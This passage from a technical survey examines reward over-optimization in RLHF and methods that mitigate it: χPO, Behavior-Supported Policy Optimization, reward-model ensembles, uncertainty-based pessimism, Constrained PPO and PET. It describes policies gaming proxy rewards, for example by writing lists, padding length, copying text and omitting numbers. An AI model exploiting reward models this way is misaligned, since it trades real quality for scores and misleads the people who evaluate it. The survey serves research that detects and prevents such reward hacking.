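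$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, replaces the logarithm of each ratio $z = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with $z + \log z$ and clips the difference between the two responses' terms to a fixed range. The new function comes from adding a chi-squared term to the KL penalty. A chi-squared penalty alone would not work because its optimal policy can give some responses zero probability, and their rewards then can't be recovered from their probabilities. Huang and colleagues show that the KL term prevents this even when its weight is small.

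Adding a chi-squared term to the KL penalty limits how much the policy can raise the probability of any one response. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by roughly $e^{R/\beta}$, whereas the mixed penalty allows a factor of about $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

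Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect with four possible responses. The reference model writes a decent response, with a true reward of 0.5, 50% of the time and an excellent one, with a reward of 1, 5% of the time. It writes two worthless responses, each with a reward of 0, 5% and 40% of the time. The average true reward is 0.30. Suppose the preference data contain neither of the two 5% responses, and the fitted reward model swaps their rewards, giving the worthless one a 1 and the excellent one a 0.

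With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-optimal policy for these scores produces the overrated response 94% of the time, and the average true reward drops to 0.03. With the mixed penalty and the same $\beta$, the optimal policy produces that response 26% of the time and the decent one 72%, and the true reward rises to 0.36. Increasing $\beta$ to 0.5 raises the KL policy's true reward to 0.33, so in this small case much of the difference comes from tuning. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap between the two penalties, each at its best setting, widens as the rare responses become rarer and the dataset grows to match.

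Several groups have observed that DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, and this also happens in the example. The decent response falls from 50% to 6%, even though it is in the data and scores well, because the probability moves to a response that no annotator saw.

The general guarantee uses a coverage coefficient, $C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$, which equals $1+\chi^2$ in the definition above. (Huang and colleagues put an extra factor of one half in their chi-squared divergence.) A policy with a low coefficient writes mostly what the reference model also writes, so preference pairs sampled from the reference model are informative about it. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that χPO learns from $n$ pairs, and compare its average true reward, $J(\hat\pi)$, with that of any other policy $\pi'$. With a suitable $\beta$, and with probability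 at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall satisfies

$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi')\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, $V$ bounds the differences between the rewards those policies imply, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. The learned policy is thus nearly as good as any policy the data cover well. Matching a policy with a coefficient of 100 takes about 50 times as many pairs as matching one with a coefficient of 2.

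The only coverage term in this formula is for the comparison policy $\pi'$. Earlier theory, as Huang and colleagues describe it, gives DPO and PPO guarantees that depend on the worst-covered policy in the class, which for a language model always includes a policy that the data barely cover. They argue that over-optimization therefore happens partly because the algorithms use the available data badly. Partial coverage is still a limit, since no method can find the excellent response in the example when the data contain no information about it. Several groups had proposed adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss to DPO, but this fails on the same example.

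The guarantee includes a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 for a reward range $R$ of 5. The best $\beta$ depends on the unknown coverage of the policy one hopes to match, although a default that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ gives a slightly weaker guarantee. The result also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reference model generated the response pairs. These assumptions may not hold in practice, and the second fails when the pairs come from another source.

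### Where practice has dropped the penalty

In 2025 several groups that trained reasoning models with rule-based rewards dropped the KL term. The case for a penalty is weaker with these rewards because a program that compares a final answer with the known solution is not learned from training data, and it can be as accurate on strange text as on ordinary text. Dropping the term also means developers don't have to run the reference model, and it lets the policy move as far from that model as a new way of reasoning requires.

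These penalties don't make a learned reward model any more accurate on unfamiliar responses. Some training runs combine a learned reward with an answer checker, and there the penalty applies to every change in the policy's text, whichever reward caused it. A $\beta$ large enough to keep the policy from exploiting the learned reward also slows the learning that the answer checker could have guided safely.

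## Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization

Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) discourages only the changes that take a policy outside the reward model's training data, whereas a KL penalty also discourages changes that the reward model can score accurately. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate which tokens could plausibly come next in that data at each point in a response, and assign every other token the lowest possible value. The method depends on whether a developer can identify, token by token, where the reward model is reliable.

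### Support instead of distance

The method borrows from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and cannot try new ones. Researchers call the policy that produced the recordings the behavior policy. An offline agent usually learns a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the sum of future rewards after action $a$ in state $s$. *LASER* (2026) describes the main difficulty in this setting, which is that the estimates can be unreliable and far too high for actions unlike the recorded ones, and a policy that maximises $Q$ then drifts towards those actions. A policy that exploits a reward model on unfamiliar text has much the same problem.

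*Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) divides the usual remedies into policy constraints, which keep the learned policy close to the data, and value regularization, which lowers the Q-function on actions missing from the data. The KL penalty is a policy constraint. BSPO uses value regularization, and Dai and colleagues claim it is the first method to do so against reward over-optimization.

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. A policy satisfies a support constraint if it only takes actions within the support of the behavior policy, but it can assign any probabilities to those actions. According to *LASER*, penalties on statistical distance may fail to exclude unfamiliar actions or may limit improvement over the behavior policy, depending on the distance measure.

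In BSPO, the state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. The behavior policy $b(a\mid s)$ is the probability that token $a$ comes next in the reward model's training data. A token is supported if $b(a\mid s) > 0$, and a response is supported if all its tokens are. Responses from stronger models in the preference data are therefore supported, even where a KL penalty would discourage them.

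### Does support predict accuracy?

Dai and colleagues assume that a single unsupported token is enough to make the reward model's score unreliable, because errors accumulate in the text that follows it. To test this, they saved the responses that a policy wrote during ordinary PPO training, paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt, and checked how often the reward model preferred the same response as a larger gold model. The two models agreed 75.91% of the time when the policy's response was supported, about as often as on held-out data, but 58.10% of the time when it contained an unsupported token, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Responses with unsupported tokens also became more common as training went on.

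Those figures come from one of three runs. The other two gave 71.56% against 62.25% and 74.81% against 59.01%, so the average gap is about 14 points rather than 18.

The gap doesn't show that unsupported tokens cause the errors. Responses with unsupported tokens are most common late in training, when the policy has changed in many other ways, and longer responses are more likely to contain one. If each token had a 0.2% chance of being unsupported, 18% of 100-token responses would contain at least one, compared with 63% of 500-token responses. The accuracy figures pool the whole run without matching responses by length or stage of training, so either could account for part of the gap. Dai and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

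### One model with two outputs

Nobody can look up $b(a\mid s)$ in the data, because almost every partial response occurs there only once. Dai and colleagues therefore train a network to predict it. Their ScoreLM keeps the output layer for tokens, which a standard reward model discards, and adds the score beside it, so the same network outputs a reward for the whole response and a probability for each next token. Its loss has one term for each output:

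$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log b(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second is the next-token prediction loss on the responses in the preference data, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.01.

At three model sizes, the ScoreLM predicted preferences about as accurately as a standard reward model. Because it uses one network for both scores and behavior probabilities, the probabilities need almost no extra memory or computation compared with standard PPO. The second term may even improve the scores, since earlier work found that reward models generalize better when they retain their ability to model language. Dai and colleagues also used ScoreLM scores to train the baselines, so any such improvement does not explain BSPO's results.

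The ScoreLM and the policy must split text into the same tokens. Two of the three proxies in the experiments use the policy's tokenizer. The smallest, GPT-2-large, does not, and Dai and colleagues do not explain how they matched its probabilities to the policy's tokens.

### The modified Bellman operator

Reinforcement learning algorithms often compute a Q-function by applying the Bellman operator again and again:

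$$(\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding token $a$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. The operator replaces a guess about a token's value with the token's own reward plus the average value of the next token that the policy would write. BSPO changes the operator for unsupported tokens only:

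$$(\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{b}Q)(s,a) = \begin{cases}(\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q)(s,a) & \text{if } b(a\mid s)>0\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$Q_{\min}$ is the lowest value any token could have. In general it equals $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the value of receiving the lowest reward forever. In RLHF only the last token receives the reward model's score, so $Q_{\min}$ can be set to the lower of zero and the lowest score.

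In the riddle from the gold and proxy experiment, a small proxy gave "A sponge" a score of 0.23 and a tornado 0.90. If the policy has written "A" and continues with the sponge 90% of the time and the tornado 10% of the time, the value of the text so far, without discounting, is $0.9\times0.23+0.1\times0.90=0.297$. The tornado then has an advantage of 0.603 and the sponge −0.067, so training moves the policy towards the tornado.

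Now suppose that "tornado" is unsupported, so that a $Q_{\min}$ of −15 replaces the proxy's inflated score for it. The value of the text so far becomes $0.9\times0.23-0.1\times15=-1.293$. The sponge's advantage is now +1.523 and the tornado's is −13.707, so training makes the sponge more likely and the tornado less likely.

The value of "A" has also fallen, from 0.297 to −1.293, although "A" is a supported token. A supported token loses value whenever the policy might follow it with an unsupported one. As the tornado's probability approaches zero, the value of "A" approaches the sponge's score of 0.23.

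### What the theorems guarantee

Dai and colleagues first prove that the modified operator is a contraction for $\gamma<1$. Applying it to two different guesses for $Q$ shrinks the largest difference between them by at least a factor of $\gamma$. For an unsupported token, the difference disappears because both guesses become $Q_{\min}$, and for a supported token, the new difference is $\gamma$ times an average of the old differences. Repeatedly applying the operator therefore makes every initial guess converge to the same Q-function, $Q_b^\pi$.

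In that function, unsupported tokens have the value $Q_{\min}$, and supported tokens have values between $Q_{\min}$ and their ordinary value. If the policy never writes unsupported tokens, supported tokens have exactly their ordinary value. The claim that BSPO leaves supported tokens alone is therefore true only once the policy writes no unsupported tokens, as the fall in the value of "A" shows.

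The remaining results apply to training that computes $Q_b^\pi$ exactly and then switches to the policy that picks the highest-valued token in every state. If no values are tied, one update removes all unsupported tokens from any policy. Each further update raises the policy's average reward until the policy is the best supported one.

This guarantee is for the proxy reward, so for each prompt the best supported policy produces the supported response with the highest proxy score. The theory does not limit how hard the policy optimises the proxy within the supported region. Under the KL optimum of the previous section, by contrast, a response's probability also depends on how often the reference model produces it.

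The proofs also don't depend on $b$ describing the reward model's data. They would hold for any division of tokens into permitted and forbidden ones, even a random one. They show that training confines the policy to the permitted tokens, but only the accuracy test above links those tokens to reliable scores.

### The algorithm

BSPO does not learn a separate Q-function. It modifies PPO's value function $V(s)$, which a network called the critic computes. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so a token's value is its reward plus the discounted value of the text that ends with it. Lowering $V$ for text that ends in an unsupported token thus lowers the value of that token, and Dai and colleagues prove that the two versions of the operator give the same Q-function. Each round of training then has six steps:

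1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The ScoreLM scores the finished responses. The rewards also include the usual per-token KL term, so BSPO adds to the KL penalty and does not replace it.
3. For each token, the software computes the error in the critic's prediction, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and combines these errors into an advantage, $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1.
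4. PPO's clipped objective turns the advantages into a loss for the policy.
5. The software sets a target for the critic at each partial response. If the most recent token has a behavior probability above $10^{-4}$, the target is the ordinary one, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. If not, the target is −15. The critic's loss is the squared distance from the target.
6. The optimiser updates the policy and the critic.

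Only the fifth step differs from PPO with a KL penalty.

How much of the −15 reaches the policy depends on $\lambda$. The value of the text just after token $t$ appears twice in the sum for $\hat A_t$, as $+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ in the first term and $-\gamma\lambda V(s_{t+1})$ in the second. Together these contribute $\gamma(1-\lambda)V(s_{t+1})$. Without discounting, the contribution to an unsupported token's advantage is the full −15 if $\lambda=0$, −0.75 if $\lambda=0.95$, a common setting, and zero if $\lambda=1$. The token after an unsupported one also receives a large positive advantage, because the critic predicted −15 and the response then continued normally. Whichever token comes next gets this bonus, so on average it doesn't favour any particular token, but it makes training noisier.

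Dai and colleagues describe the algorithm as consistent with their theory and do not discuss this effect. Their list of training settings omits $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the weight of the KL penalty, so readers cannot tell how strong the penalty was in their experiments.

### Results with a gold reward model

The main experiments follow the design of Gao and colleagues. Dai and colleagues trained a gold model, based on Llama3-8B, on 57,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from many language models. They then relabelled 30,000 examples with the gold model and used them to train proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model.

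The experiments compared BSPO with five baselines: PPO without a penalty, PPO with a KL penalty, Constrained PPO (which caps the proxy reward), and two ways of combining an ensemble of four reward models. The proxy reward rose with every method, but most of the baselines over-optimized. BSPO's gold reward kept rising at all three proxy model sizes and ended highest.

In the baselines that over-optimized, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as the gold reward deteriorated, while under BSPO it stayed low throughout. The baselines' training does not take support into account, so the rise is useful evidence that unsupported tokens are linked to over-optimization. The low count under BSPO mostly confirms that the critic works as intended, because BSPO trains the policy to avoid those tokens.

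In a more informative comparison, which used several KL coefficients, the gold reward under a KL penalty alone rose only while the policy stayed fairly close to its starting point. With BSPO, it continued to rise at larger KL divergences. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, runs with different KL penalties all followed the same curve of gold reward against distance, so BSPO appears to depart from that curve. Dai and colleagues conclude that the region within a given distance of the starting model does not match the region where the proxy is accurate.

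BSPO kept its advantage under several changes to the set-up. When the researchers corrupted 15% of the proxy's training labels, every method reached a lower gold reward, but BSPO still did best. It also did best when they trained the proxy on 20,000 pairs from another dataset, AlpacaFarm. Setting the minimum value anywhere from −10 to −25 made little difference. Thresholds from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ worked, while $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$ slowed improvement, probably because $10^{-3}$ excluded acceptable tokens and $10^{-7}$ allowed unfamiliar ones. A developer without a gold model would need another way to find this range.

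BSPO also won about 74% of comparisons with DPO and 70% of comparisons with a variant of DPO that adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss. Dai and colleagues attribute this to exploration, which lets BSPO discover good responses outside the preference data, whereas DPO learns only from the pairs in that data. They did not test χPO, the version of DPO with a chi-squared term.

### GPT-4o as the judge

A gold model is more consistent than people are, so Dai and colleagues ran another test with GPT-4o in place of human raters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback's original preferences, used it to train policies with three methods, and had GPT-4o compare checkpoints from the middle and end of training with the starting model. The table shows how often each checkpoint won.

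| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

PPO's proxy reward rose, but its final policy was slightly worse than the one it started from. BSPO was the only method that kept improving. Its final policy beat PPO's in 63.1% of direct comparisons and the ensemble's in 56.8%.

This experiment had no KL-penalty baseline, so it does not show that BSPO beats the method developers are most likely to use. The judge, GPT-4o, is also related to GPT-4, the source of UltraFeedback's preferences. If both models favour a certain style, the reward model will learn to give that style high scores, and the judge will give them too.

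### A later comparison by another group

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested BSPO as a baseline for their own method, which gives less weight to responses that a small change in the reward model would move from above average to below average. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and to follow AlpacaFarm instructions. Their main baseline was Dr.GRPO, a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several responses to a prompt and uses each response's score minus the group's average as the advantage, so it needs no critic.

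The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a gold model preferred the policy's response to one written by a person. An asterisk marks a result from a single run, and the other figures are averages of three runs.

| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr.GRPO | BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 40.4 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 50.0* |
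| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 63.1* |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 31.3* |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 43.8* |

BSPO clearly helped the two smaller policies on summaries, and with Qwen2.5 1.5B it beat every other method in the study. With the two larger policies, it did worse than Dr.GRPO. On AlpacaFarm, its lead over Dr.GRPO was within the variation between runs, and both methods left the policy worse than before training. This decline conflicts with the steady improvement Dai and colleagues reported on the same dataset, though they used a different policy, proxy and judge.

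These results warrant some caution because Ono and colleagues were promoting a competing method, although they tuned every method by its gold win rate. They also switched the gold model from an 8-billion-parameter reward model to GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger summarization policies, so BSPO's ranking may have changed because of the new gold model rather than the policy's size.

The source of the preference pairs may matter too. Ono and colleagues sampled theirs from the model they then trained. This keeps the behavior policy close to the reference model, so BSPO loses its main advantage over a KL penalty, which is that it permits good responses the reference model rarely generates. UltraFeedback's responses came from a mixture of models, so BSPO could permit a wider range of responses. Neither group tested this explanation by varying the source of the pairs.

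Confining the policy may do more harm than good when the proxy is accurate enough for Dr.GRPO to reach 89.9%. BSPO gives every unsupported token the same minimum value, whether it would improve the response or ruin it. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), a paper on offline reinforcement learning outside language, argues for treating the two cases differently. Its method sorts unfamiliar actions into beneficial and detrimental ones, and its critic predicted higher returns for the beneficial ones. This is weak evidence, because offline methods treat a critic's predictions about unfamiliar actions as unreliable, but a uniform minimum does rule out any benefit from such actions.

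### Plausible tokens, unfamiliar responses

In the theory, a token is unsupported only if its probability is exactly zero. A language model's output layer gives every token a nonzero probability, so under this definition the ScoreLM would support every token and BSPO would reduce to PPO. Dai and colleagues introduce the threshold of $10^{-4}$ to allow for errors in the predicted probabilities, but in practice it alone determines which tokens count as supported.

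A fixed threshold for single tokens can be both too strict and too lenient. For example, BSPO treats a 200-token response as unsupported if 199 tokens have a behavior probability of 0.5 and one, perhaps part of a rare but correct name, has a probability of 0.00005. The total log-probability of this response is about −148. Another 200-token response, in which every token has a probability of 0.001, passes at every token even though its log-probability is about −1,382 and it is far less like the training data.

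If 20 tokens clear the threshold at each position, there are about $10^{130}$ supported responses of 100 tokens, while the preference data contain some tens of thousands of responses. A policy can therefore assemble familiar words into an argument, a format or a falsehood unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Language models also tend to give high probability to text that continues an existing pattern, so a repetitive response may appear better supported as it gets longer. Dai and colleagues do not consider these cases. The accuracy of about 74% on supported responses suggests that such cases were not common in the experiments, but a policy under stronger optimisation would be more likely to find them.

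Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model. In-distribution errors therefore remain. Long or flattering answers that raters overrate fall within the supported region, and the best policy in that region exploits the error as far as the region allows. In their measurements of response length, PPO's responses approached the maximum, while BSPO's settled between those and the short ones that a KL penalty produced. BSPO can plausibly prevent extreme padding, because responses in the data would normally have ended by then and any further token has a low probability. The policy can still prefer the longer of two ordinary answers.

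The BSPO paper also concedes that the reward model may be unable to score any response to an unfamiliar prompt reliably. BSPO would probably not detect such a case. If the preference data contain no questions about tax law, for example, the ScoreLM still predicts fluent text about tax when given a tax prompt. Every token of a fluent answer therefore passes BSPO's check, although the reward model has no basis for judging whether the answer is right.

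BSPO also depends on PPO's critic, but many developers now use GRPO and similar methods, which have no critic. Ono and colleagues measured 9.9 seconds per training step for BSPO against 7.5 for Dr.GRPO with the 1-billion-parameter policy, and 13.4 against 10.7 with the 1.5-billion-parameter one. These figures do not contradict the claim of negligible overhead, because that claim compares BSPO with PPO. A version without a critic could give the lowest possible score to any response that contains an unsupported token, but it would then discourage every token in the response equally, even if only one in several hundred was unsupported.

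## Ensembles and pessimistic reward models

BSPO gives every unsupported token the same minimum value. Pessimistic methods instead estimate how uncertain each response's reward is and lower the score more when the uncertainty is greater.

The reason is that a policy does not write a random sample of responses. If a reward model overrates and underrates responses equally often, its errors cancel in a random sample, but training moves the policy towards high scores and so towards overrated responses. An underrated response is only a missed opportunity. Pessimistic training therefore considers a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that are all plausible given the preference data, and maximises the average reward under the worst of them:

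$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

If $\mathcal{R}$ is too small, it may leave out the true reward, and the policy can still exploit errors. If it is too large, almost any unfamiliar response looks bad and the policy hardly improves.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained on the same preferences with different random seeds. The models should agree where the data determine the score and disagree where each extrapolates in its own way. Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the plain average $\bar r$ of $k$ scores with two conservative rules, one worst-case and one variance-weighted:

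$$r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Suppose four reward models score three answers to the same question, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | Four scores | Average | Worst case | Variance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Strange and wrong | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, −0.2 | 0.70 | −0.2 | 0.56 |
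| Padded and wrong | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

The average ranks the strange answer above the correct one, although one model gives the strange answer a very low score. Both conservative rules reverse that ranking. None of the rules helps with the padded answer, because all four models overrate it.

The worst-case rule also requires scores on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so one model may score every answer to a question 5 points higher than another does. The minimum then always comes from the lower-scoring model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls all the models' scores towards zero.

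The three rules are related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward of a response as a probability distribution $p$, for example with equal weight on each model's score. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a more pessimistic distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ for every nat of KL divergence between them. The resulting reward is

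$$\tilde r = \min_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can barely move and $\tilde r$ approaches the average. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the worst case. If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula reduces to $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance-weighted rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. For the strange answer, the exact formula with $\beta = 1$ gives 0.54, close to the variance-weighted score of 0.56 in the table. But a large $\lambda$ can make the variance-weighted rule more pessimistic than any member of the ensemble. With $\beta = 0.1$, or $\lambda = 5$, it gives −0.68, which is lower than any of the four scores, while the exact formula gives −0.06.

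Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the KL penalty on the policy as $\beta$, which removes the need to tune $\lambda$, but they ran no experiments. They also note that five models give a poor estimate of the variance, with a relative error of about 71% for normally distributed scores. A standard Bayesian treatment of the same uncertain reward instead produces $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$, so uncertainty raises the score. Pessimism is therefore a defence against exploitation and does not follow from uncertainty alone.

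### What ensembles prevented and what they missed

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold and proxy experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, ensembles of five proxies, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In half of their comparisons, they flipped 25% of the proxies' training labels to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

In best-of-$n$ sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than a single model's when labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The conservative rules showed no over-optimization even at $n = 12{,}500$, but averaging the models' scores did when labels were noisy. In PPO, the conservative rules only reduced over-optimization unless they were combined with a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough to stop it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered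 the final gold reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They suspected that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network would make the same mistakes. They therefore pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model on human preference labels five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

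The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining scored each other's top choices highly, while models with different pretraining rated those choices much lower. Models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed seem to share many errors, probably because they share the representations learned in pretraining.

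An ensemble of separately pretrained models therefore detects more errors. With best-of-$n$ sampling on summaries, a larger reward model scored its choices above those of the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for a single model. The plain average usually did as well as the conservative rules, and the minimum did worse overall, contrary to what Coste and colleagues' results would suggest. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score fell least often with separately pretrained ensembles. A different language model, which had not seen the preference data, detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model, so the larger reward model probably shared some of the errors.

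Eisenstein and colleagues then found five hacks that persisted even with ensembles of separately pretrained reward models. About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data were lists, compared with about 50% of the responses after training. Summaries of posts doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the posts. Policies trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

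Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the models' high scores for lists did not come from a bias in the labels. The models all seem to have made the same extrapolation error. For length and copying, the preference data did contain a slight bias, which training exaggerated.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Ensembles performed worse than BSPO in Dai and colleagues' tests, and they also require training and running several reward models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation by using a single shared network with several linear output layers, and takes the minimum of their scores. However, the ensemble's members then have the same representations, which Eisenstein and colleagues identified as the source of shared errors.

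Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. Its last layer represents a response as a vector $e(x,y)$, called an embedding, and multiplies it by a weight vector $\phi$ to get the score. Pretraining on large amounts of text makes the embedding fairly general, they argue, whereas $\phi$ depends entirely on the preference data. They estimate the uncertainty in the score as

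$$U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^{\top}M^{-1}e(x,y)}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{i} e_i e_i^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over all responses in the preference data, $b$ sets the confidence level and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $M$ invertible. Suppose the embedding has two dimensions, $\lambda = 1$, and all 99 responses in the data have the embedding $(1,0)$. A new response with that embedding has an uncertainty of $0.1b$. A response at $(0,1)$, a direction that the data never cover, has an uncertainty of $b$.

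Their algorithm, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), finds the single weight vector, within the range consistent with the data, that is worst for the policy as a whole, rather than subtracting $U$ from each score. To avoid excessive pessimism, it compares the policy with a set of acceptable reference responses under the same weights. If $g$ is the difference between the average embeddings of the policy's responses and the reference responses, the worst weights lower the policy's relative reward by $b\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}$. This penalizes the policy for moving its average embedding in a direction that the data cover poorly. If half of its responses move in one such direction and half move equally far in the opposite one, the penalty is zero, because a wrong weight would overrate one half as much as it underrated the other. The penalty appears once training starts to favour the overrated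 half.

AdvPO's uncertainty formula assumes an infinitely wide network. Computing $M$ also requires the reward model's training data, which developers using another group's reward model may not have.

### A ceiling on the proxy reward

Constrained PPO, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets a ceiling on the average proxy reward instead of estimating uncertainty for individual responses. The ceiling is the score beyond which the reward model is assumed to stop being useful. When the policy's average proxy reward rises above the ceiling, the algorithm reduces the proxy's weight in the training objective, and it increases the weight again when the average falls below the ceiling.

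A ceiling on the proxy score is hard to set because no fixed score marks the point where gold reward starts to fall. In the riddle from the gold and proxy experiment, the tornado answer and the pothole answer both had high proxy scores, but only the pothole answer had a high gold score. A ceiling below both proxy scores would have discouraged the better answer along with the worse one. Average scores have the same problem, since Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. A ceiling measured in a run with one penalty may therefore be too high or too low for a run with another. To find the ceiling, a developer has to measure true quality during training, which would also make early stopping possible.

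### Fine-tuning the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model before training the policy. Their method, PET, lowers the scores of responses that a policy would seek out, except where the preference data support those scores. It looks for the reward function that solves

$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\pi}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\Big) + \eta\,L(r)$$

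where $L$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference data and a smaller $\eta$ makes the reward more pessimistic. Training a policy and a reward model against each other is often unstable. PET avoids this by considering only policies that use best-of-$n$ sampling. Among these, the one with the highest average reward under $r$ is the one that uses $r$ itself to choose, so sampling solves the inner maximisation and no policy needs training at that stage. The whole procedure has four steps:

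1. Fit an ordinary reward model to the preference data.
2. For each prompt in a batch, sample 64 responses from the supervised fine-tuned model and keep the one with the highest current score. Sample one more response as the reference.
3. Update the reward model to reduce the gap between the two scores and the loss on preference pairs. Repeat steps 2 and 3.
4. Train the policy on the finished reward model with PPO, without a KL penalty.

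If nothing in the data resembles a strange, high-scoring response, step 3 can lower its score without increasing the loss on preference pairs. If the response resembles ones that annotators preferred, lowering its score makes the reward model worse at predicting their choices. This increases the loss, which limits how far step 3 lowers the score.

Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts and had a larger language model compare the summaries with human-written ones. The table shows the results with PPO.

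| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

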